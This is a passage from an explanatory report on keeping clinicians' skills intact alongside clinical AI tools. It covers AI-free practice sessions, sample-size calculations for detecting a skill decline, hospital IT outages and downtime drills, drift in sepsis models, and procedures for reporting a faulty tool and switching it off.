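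The framework depends on learners judging their own ability accurately, which they often don't. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which 157 first-year medical students interviewed and examined virtual patients, and at least 95% overestimated their performance. In a teaching hospital, it would be safer for a supervisor to give learners access to the AI one task at a time. For example, a radiology resident might read 100 chest X-rays alone, and the department would switch on the AI once she reached an agreed standard on a separate test.

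No study has shown that this order of learning produces better doctors. The small Kraków study described earlier suggests the opposite, since endoscopists who trained with AI later found more adenomas unaided than those who trained without it. But the AI in that study marked places to look, and a tool that supplies the whole diagnosis could affect learning differently. Restrictions are therefore easiest to justify for tools that supply the whole diagnosis.

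### Keeping qualified staff in practice

For experienced clinicians, the simplest method is a scheduled AI-free session. An endoscopy unit might switch off the detection program for one morning a month and afterwards have the endoscopists review any growths they missed. Ong and colleagues also propose unannounced breaks from AI to check whether staff are ready to work without it. These could give quite different results from scheduled sessions because they show how staff work on an ordinary day, when they haven't prepared.

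Unaided work alone may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish endoscopists did almost half their colonoscopies without AI after the program arrived, yet their unaided detection rate fell. That is far more unaided work than any department is likely to schedule for practice. The Japanese endoscopists had a similar mix of aided and unaided cases, and their rate did not fall. If the Polish decline was real and came from reduced attention, feedback on what each endoscopist missed might matter more than the number of AI-free cases.

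A department could also set a minimum number of unaided cases for each clinician. Ong and colleagues call this a manual proficiency quota but don't suggest a number. The results would give the department a baseline for noticing changes in both the clinician and the AI. A quota of, say, 50 cases a year would at least show who gets no unaided practice, but a clinician could meet it while searching carelessly in every case. Verdonk instead proposes minimum levels of unaided proficiency, which require a test.

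Ong and colleagues report that the UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images. Most doctors take no similar tests after passing their specialist exams. A radiology department could run such a test twice a year on old scans with known outcomes. Each radiologist would read the same set alone, receive her results privately, and go through her mistakes with a colleague. The department would change the scans each time so that nobody could remember the answers.

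Clinicians can do a simpler version for themselves. In ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors' critical thinking, study finds*, Fares Alahdab of the University of Missouri recommends that students regularly study and assess themselves without AI to see whether their own reasoning remains intact. Wachter suggests that the AI could occasionally prompt the clinician for an opinion before showing its output, which would need no separate session. Using commit-first reading this way, on only a sample of cases, would take much less time than using it on all of them.

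Adoption among qualified staff seems to be at an early stage. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. But the named examples here all concern students and trainees, except for the UK screening programme, which tests its graders to check quality and consistency, not to counter the effects of AI.

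### How long it takes to notice a decline

The Hospitalist reports that the Polish study's lead researchers advise endoscopists to track their own detection rates with and without AI. It also quotes Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist, who says his own rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in fewer than 100 colonoscopies.

His estimate is reasonable. If an endoscopist's true rate is 28%, her rate in a set of 100 colonoscopies will usually fall between 19% and 37%. Even if her skill has not changed, she has about a one in five chance of seeing a drop of at least six points between two such sets. If her true rate has fallen from 28% to 22%, a standard statistical test on two sets of 100 would detect the drop only about one time in six.

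To find out how many colonoscopies she needs, she first has to choose how often she is willing to be wrong. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and should detect a real fall 80% of the time. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for *n*, the number of unaided colonoscopies in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ (0.28 − 0.22)²

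The first part of the formula reflects how sure she wants to be, and the second measures how much results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number needed, which makes small falls very hard to detect. The formula gives about 813, and a slightly more exact version gives about 820.

Suppose an endoscopist does 400 colonoscopies a year, but only 80 of them without AI once her unit has installed it. She could do about 800 unaided colonoscopies in two years before the installation, but the same number would take her ten years afterwards.

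| Method | Unaided colonoscopies needed after AI arrives | Time at 80 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two equal periods | 820 | About 10 years |
| Use a very long earlier record that fixes her starting rate at 28% | 420 | About 5 years |
| Compare two equal periods, but accept a false alarm for one in five endoscopists whose skill is unchanged | 295 | Almost 4 years |

The last method is too unreliable for judging anyone's competence. It could still be useful if an alarm led only to something harmless, such as a colleague watching a few of the clinician's recorded examinations.

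Ten endoscopists together would do 800 unaided colonoscopies a year, so their unit could detect a shared fall of this size in about a year, provided each did the same share of the work in both periods. But the pooled figure wouldn't show who had declined, and a sharp fall in one person could go unnoticed if the other nine stayed stable.

Testing a radiologist on selected cases is much faster than measuring her performance in ordinary screening because the test can include a higher proportion of cancers. To detect a fall in her sensitivity from 80% to 60%, a department would need about 80 cancers in each test. She could read those, mixed with normal scans, over several sessions. In ordinary screening, with about six cancers per 1,000 women, she would have to read more than 13,000 women's mammograms to see 80 cancers. But as with the supervised video test proposed earlier, a good score would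 not rule out reduced attention at work.

### What unaided practice costs patients

If the AI improves care, real patients seen in AI-free sessions lose that benefit. Wachter argues that keeping AI out of medicine is not a neutral decision, because existing care already fails many people, and the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to switching it off for practice. Patients of skilled clinicians may lose the most. In a Danish study that the AAMC describes, experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose by more than 12% with AI, while inexperienced endoscopists did not improve significantly. In the Norwegian trial, however, detection rose among inexperienced endoscopists instead.

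Suppose AI raises an endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 33%, and her unit has her do 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it. She will find adenomas in ten fewer of those 200 patients than she would with AI (200 × 5%).

Suppose this practice keeps her unaided detection rate at 28% instead of letting it fall to 22%, and the program is unavailable for ten of her other 800 colonoscopies. She would then find adenomas in 0.6 more of those ten patients on average (10 × 6%), far short of the ten more patients needed to break even. To make up the rest, the practice would have to raise her detection rate by about 1.2 percentage points in the 790 colonoscopies she does with AI. That could happen if practice keeps her searching actively, so that she finds growths the program misses, but no study has measured this effect.

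The calculation would favour practice without AI more for a task in which an unaided clinician's mistake can kill within the hour. For colonoscopy, it suggests practising in ways that don't take the tool away from patients. Recorded examinations with known results are the obvious choice, and they also give the feedback that live cases lack. In breast screening with two readers, one could work without AI while the other uses it, and they could swap each month. During a colonoscopy, a colleague could watch the program's marks on a screen hidden from the endoscopist and speak up before she moves past a growth she has missed. Nobody has tested the last two arrangements as ways of preserving skill, and the colonoscopy version needs an extra trained person in the room.

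Some units will still want AI-free sessions with real patients, because a recording can't reproduce the whole task. They could choose examinations where a miss would do the least harm, much as pilots choose good weather to practise flying without the autopilot. They should also tell patients that the AI will be off, because a patient can reasonably ask for the examination most likely to find a cancer.

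## How are staff prepared for a system that is down or silently wrong?

Being able to work unaided helps only if clinicians know when to do it. That is obvious in an outage, when the screen goes blank or shows an error, but not when the system fails silently. A silent failure can happen because the patient population has changed, a software update has altered the scores, or a data feed has broken. With a broken feed, a sepsis model might stop receiving blood results and treat the missing values as normal.

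A hospital can also lose a model that was working well if its supplier or a government withdraws it. A US export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to disable two language models for all customers on 12 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026), but Mythos 5 came back only for selected US organisations (Newsday, 2026). There are no known reports of a clinical tool that stopped working as a result, but this is weak evidence that none did, since suppliers don't always say which model their software uses.

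Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a company selling a clinical tool could have switched it to one of them. Doctors would then have seen the same screen with a different model behind it, whose typical mistakes they had never learned. A withdrawal can become a silent failure this way unless the supplier tells the hospital about the change and somebody retests the tool.

### What outages have done to care

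Most evidence on outages concerns patient records and laboratory systems, and none of the incidents below is known to have started with an AI tool. The incidents are still relevant because AI tools get their data from these systems and because staff had to do by hand what they normally left to a computer.

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted most of the computer systems of Ireland's public health service, which switched off all its IT to contain the attack. PwC's *Independent Post Incident Review* (2021) reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services that morning and that radiotherapy stopped at five centres. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but only about half the applications were working a month after the attack, and recovery took more than four months.

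For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held focus groups with 36 of the service's staff. Many of their colleagues had never recorded care on paper, and more experienced staff had to teach them during the crisis. The backup systems held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon became useless. Radiotherapy staff couldn't tell patients not to come because they couldn't identify who was due for treatment, and clinicians reconstructed some very high doses from memory. Services that still used paper hardly noticed the attack.

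Experience with paper charts doesn't fully prepare staff to work without electronic records. A ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 locked staff at Ascension, a US chain of 140 hospitals, out of patient records and some ordering systems, and Ascension didn't finish restoring the records until 14 June. In KFF Health News' *Experts*, Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse, says she nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug because she couldn't scan it as usual. She had used paper charts for about half her career, but she says hospitals then had ways of getting paper orders quickly to other departments, which no longer existed. Another nurse, who nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic, said he had received no training for the attack, although Ascension said its teams were trained for such disruptions. The reporters couldn't check the nurses' accounts against patient records.

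One supplier's failure can also disrupt many hospitals. On 3 June 2024, criminals launched a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. By late September, the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports nearly 600 safety incidents and 170 cases of patient harm, two of them severe. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one patient died unexpectedly, and that the hospital trust said a long wait for a blood test result had contributed.

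A visible outage in one system can cause a silent failure in another. Everyone in those hospitals knew the laboratory had problems, but a risk score that depends on blood results might have kept running on old or missing values, and staff could easily have overlooked that.

Outages can also happen without an attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used automated internet scans to find hospital services that had stopped responding. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the outages they timed lasted more than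 two days. The internet scans can't show what happened to patients or whether a hospital had a workaround. Tully and colleagues think some doctors probably lost decision support along with patient records.

A few studies have estimated deaths during cyberattacks on hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. In one, deaths among US hospital patients rose by 34% to 38% while ransomware kept systems down. In another, the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one under attack. The second result is presumably based on few patients. Both results come from attacks that disabled many systems at once, and losing one AI tool would normally do much less harm.

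A system can still have less obvious faults after a visible failure appears to be fixed. In January 2026, a hardware fault cut clinicians in southern New Zealand hospitals off from drug doses, test results and notes for most of a day. Managers announced that evening that they had resolved it, but at least one application was still not pulling data through correctly the next day, a senior employee says in RNZ's *Public Service Association says southern hospitals experienced major IT outage* (2026). The following month, clinical documents failed to display or save, and one doctor had to rewrite lost discharge summaries, according to the Otago Daily Times' *IT issues continue to plague Southern hospitals*. When staff hear that a system is working again, they should check its first few outputs against another source.

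### How a downtime drill works

A downtime drill rehearses the change to manual work and the change back. The US government's health IT office recommends holding one unannounced at least once a year, in ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide for hospitals that lose access to electronic records. The guide describes what a hospital should have ready. A drill can test those preparations in the order in which staff would need them:

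1. **Trigger.** A coordinator tells a ward that its records are unavailable and starts a clock. The written policy should state when to declare downtime and who can do it.
2. **Roles.** One named person leads the clinical response and another the technical one.
3. **Substitutes.** Staff find the paper forms, of which each area should hold at least eight hours' supply. They follow a short reference card and log in to a read-only copy of the records, which may need a different password. New patients get temporary record numbers.
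4. **Communication.** Managers pass messages through a chain of mobile phone calls, because email and internet phones may have failed too.
5. **Return to service.** Staff enter what they wrote on paper and match the temporary numbers to the permanent records. Technicians restart the links between systems in order, since a careless restart can lose or corrupt data without any warning.
6. **Debrief.** The team works out what took longest and who didn't know what to do, and changes the plan.

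Enough forms for eight hours would have covered most of the CrowdStrike outages, but not Ascension's separate outage, which lasted over five weeks. John Clark, a pharmacy manager at the University of Michigan, told KFF Health News that most emergency plans assume an outage of one to three days. A hospital could prepare for a longer one by skipping ahead in a drill to the second day, when the forms have run out and the staff who know the old methods have gone home. It could also use the drill to decide which systems to restore first. PwC found that the Irish health service had no list of priorities, so its technicians couldn't start with the most urgent systems.

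There is little evidence on whether drills make patients safer. ONC rates staff training as "required", which means that federal rules call for it, not that a trial has shown it to work. None of the outage studies above compared hospitals that had rehearsed with hospitals that had not. *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (Dameff, Selzer and colleagues, 2019) describes three simulated emergencies that teach clinicians to recognise when a hacked medical device is harming a patient. It explains how to build and run such exercises but does not measure their effect on later care.

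The case for drills therefore rests mostly on the experience of staff who had to learn during an emergency. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* cites a survey of surgical residents at a trauma centre that ransomware disrupted for two months. Residents who were good with digital systems struggled with manual ones, so senior surgeons had to teach them while treating patients.

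The contingency guide covers records. ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), the series it belongs to, covers AI in a separate guide on the responsibilities of organisations and individuals.

### A drill for a stroke-imaging tool

The same six steps can be adapted to a single AI tool. Suppose a hospital has software that examines brain scans as they arrive. If it suspects a bleed or a blocked artery, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and sends a message to the stroke team. If the software stops working, the radiologist can still open every scan, but they appear in order of arrival. A scan that the software would have put first waits 48 minutes if eight others are ahead of it and each takes six minutes to read. Straw and colleagues list stroke among the conditions in which a delay of minutes to hours can decide the outcome.

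Noticing the failure may be the hardest part. The stroke team receives no message both when the software has found nothing and when it has stopped working. The department therefore needs to watch how many scans the software has processed, not only how many strokes it has flagged. If it normally processes ten scans an hour, arriving at random, the chance of none in half an hour is less than 1% (*e*⁻⁵), so a gap that long is good reason to raise the alarm.

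At night, with two scans an hour, the chance of a half-hour with no scans is 37% (*e*⁻¹). Staff would have to wait two and a half hours for equally strong evidence. An automatic test scan every 15 minutes would reveal the failure much sooner.

The drill below is a proposal that nobody has tested.

| Step | What the team rehearses |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A radiographer sees that the last processed scan is 30 minutes old, or that a test scan has failed. She calls the duty radiologist, who declares the tool down. |
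| Roles | The radiologist takes charge of the list, a radiographer sorts new scans by urgency, and a technician calls the supplier. |
| Manual substitute | Emergency doctors phone the radiologist about every suspected stroke, and she reads those scans first. |
| Communication | The emergency department, wards and stroke team hear by phone that the absence of a message no longer means anything. Each shift repeats this at handover. |
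| Return to service | A technician runs scans with known answers through the tool. The radiologist checks that someone has read every scan from the outage, and the stroke team expects late messages about old scans. |
| Debrief | The team reviews how long it took to notice the failure and to read the most urgent scan. |

Phone calls help only patients whose doctors already suspect a stroke. The software might also have flagged an elderly man with an unsuspected bleed after a fall. To find him, the radiologist could take a quick first look at every waiting scan. At 30 seconds each, eight scans would take four minutes. She would probably see a large bleed but could miss a subtle blockage, so she would still have to read each scan properly afterwards.

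The hospital can run the drill without putting patients at risk. The software stays on, but only a colleague can see its ranking, and that colleague interrupts if the software flags a real patient. The coordinator adds an old scan of a known stroke as the last of the eight scans and times how long the radiologist takes to reach it. At least one drill should take place at night, when fewer people are available and the failure is harder to notice.

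### When the advice goes wrong without warning

The University of Michigan's hospital, whose researchers later published the outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, turned off the model's alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and that the model was raising spurious alarms. The model had been trained on data from patients admitted before the pandemic, and a fever in the spring of 2020 was much more likely than before to come from the virus. Such a change in a model's performance after installation is called drift.

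Wong and colleagues (2021) measured the same effect more widely in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. As the pandemic began, the number of patients in these hospitals fell by 35%, while daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient as before (1.43 ÷ 0.65). Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so more of them may have had sepsis.

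A model that alerts too rarely is much harder to notice than one that alerts too often, because extra alarms interrupt people, who then complain. In the San Diego emergency departments described earlier, each nurse received an average of 1.65 sepsis alerts a month. If alerts arrive at random, a nurse has a 19% chance of receiving none in a normal month (*e*⁻¹·⁶⁵), so she can infer almost nothing from a month without alerts. A department with 100 such nurses would expect about 165 alerts a month, and that number would almost never halve by chance. Someone therefore has to count alerts for the whole department.

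Counting alerts won't reveal that a model is raising the usual number for the wrong patients. A reviewer can look for this by checking how many patients who turned out to have sepsis had triggered an alert before treatment began. The San Diego system's threshold was meant to catch 80% of cases. If only 10 of the last 20 patients with sepsis had triggered an alert, the system has probably deteriorated, because a system that still caught 80% would catch 10 or fewer of 20 only about 0.3% of the time.

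Front-line staff can't do these calculations during a shift, but they see individual patients before any reviewer does. Training can teach them which signs to look for:

| What staff may notice | Possible cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| A score doesn't change after a very abnormal blood result | Broken data feed | Compare the time of the score with the time of the result |
| Alerts suddenly become much more common | Different patients or a new threshold | Ask whether the ward has started taking other patients, or whether anyone has updated the software |
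| Staff keep finding sepsis in patients with low scores | Any of the causes above | Look up the last few such patients together |
| The marks or the wording look different from last week's | An update or a substitute model | Check the version number |

The list does not include a single wrong alert. When four in five alerts are false even in a system that is working properly, one more is no sign of failure, and if staff reported every one, the useful reports would be hard to find. But a score that leaves out a new blood result is worth reporting even once, because one example may be enough to reveal a broken data feed.

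### Reporting a failure and switching off the tool

Warning signs help only if someone is responsible for acting on them. The attackers in Ireland were inside the health service's network for eight weeks before they encrypted it. PwC found that staff and security software had detected their activity several times, but the service never opened an investigation. The day before the encryption, the service's antivirus provider emailed the security team about unresolved threats. A nurse's email about odd sepsis scores could also be ignored if it goes to a general IT inbox.

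Each AI tool therefore needs a named clinician to receive reports, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. A report can be short, but it should give the patient, the time, what the system displayed, what the reporter expected and why, and the software version if it is visible. A screenshot helps because the score may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The named clinician should tell the reporter what she found, or people will stop reporting.

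Fear can also stop staff from reporting problems. Some of the physicians interviewed about AI and the law avoided feedback buttons for legal reasons, and Straw and colleagues found Reddit posts by hospital staff who said fear for their jobs had discouraged them from reporting problems during cyberattacks. A confidential route outside the hospital may help. In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) began accepting reports of errors by clinical AI tools through its free, confidential reporting network. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can alert manufacturers and other hospitals. Other hospitals using the same software might then learn of a fault before it harms their patients.

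ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of cases, respondents said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey can't show how often decision support fails, because it included software that writes notes and the respondents may not be typical. But the large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals have no dependable way to detect wrong or misleading outputs.

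The authority to switch off a tool should depend on how widely it would be switched off. Any clinician can disregard its advice about her own patient. Suspending it for a whole ward affects other clinicians' patients, so a senior clinician on duty should make that decision, at any hour. If sepsis scores stop using blood results at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the ward should not have to wait for a committee that meets on Thursday. The committee can decide later whether to repair, replace or retire the tool.

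Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a hospital that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people will have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties will apply from the same dates as the article's training duty. The article doesn't specify who in the hospital should decide to suspend a system, so the hospital's own policy has to name someone.

Suspending a faulty tool can also do harm, because it may still catch some patients whom staff would miss. If the stroke software has begun to overlook small blockages but still finds large bleeds, the hospital could keep its messages on and tell everyone what it misses. That works only if someone has identified the fault. When nobody knows what is wrong, it is usually safer to hide the advice and start the manual procedure from the drill. The software can keep running in the background so that technicians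 can compare its output with what clinicians find.

A hospital should require more evidence to switch the tool back on than to switch it off. It should know what went wrong and test the repaired version on cases from recent local patients with known outcomes, including some like those it failed on. Staff then need to be told what changed, because the tool's weaknesses may no longer be the ones they learned about in training. Someone should also review the patients seen between the start of the fault and its discovery, since a scan the software wrongly ranked as routine may still be waiting for a radiologist.
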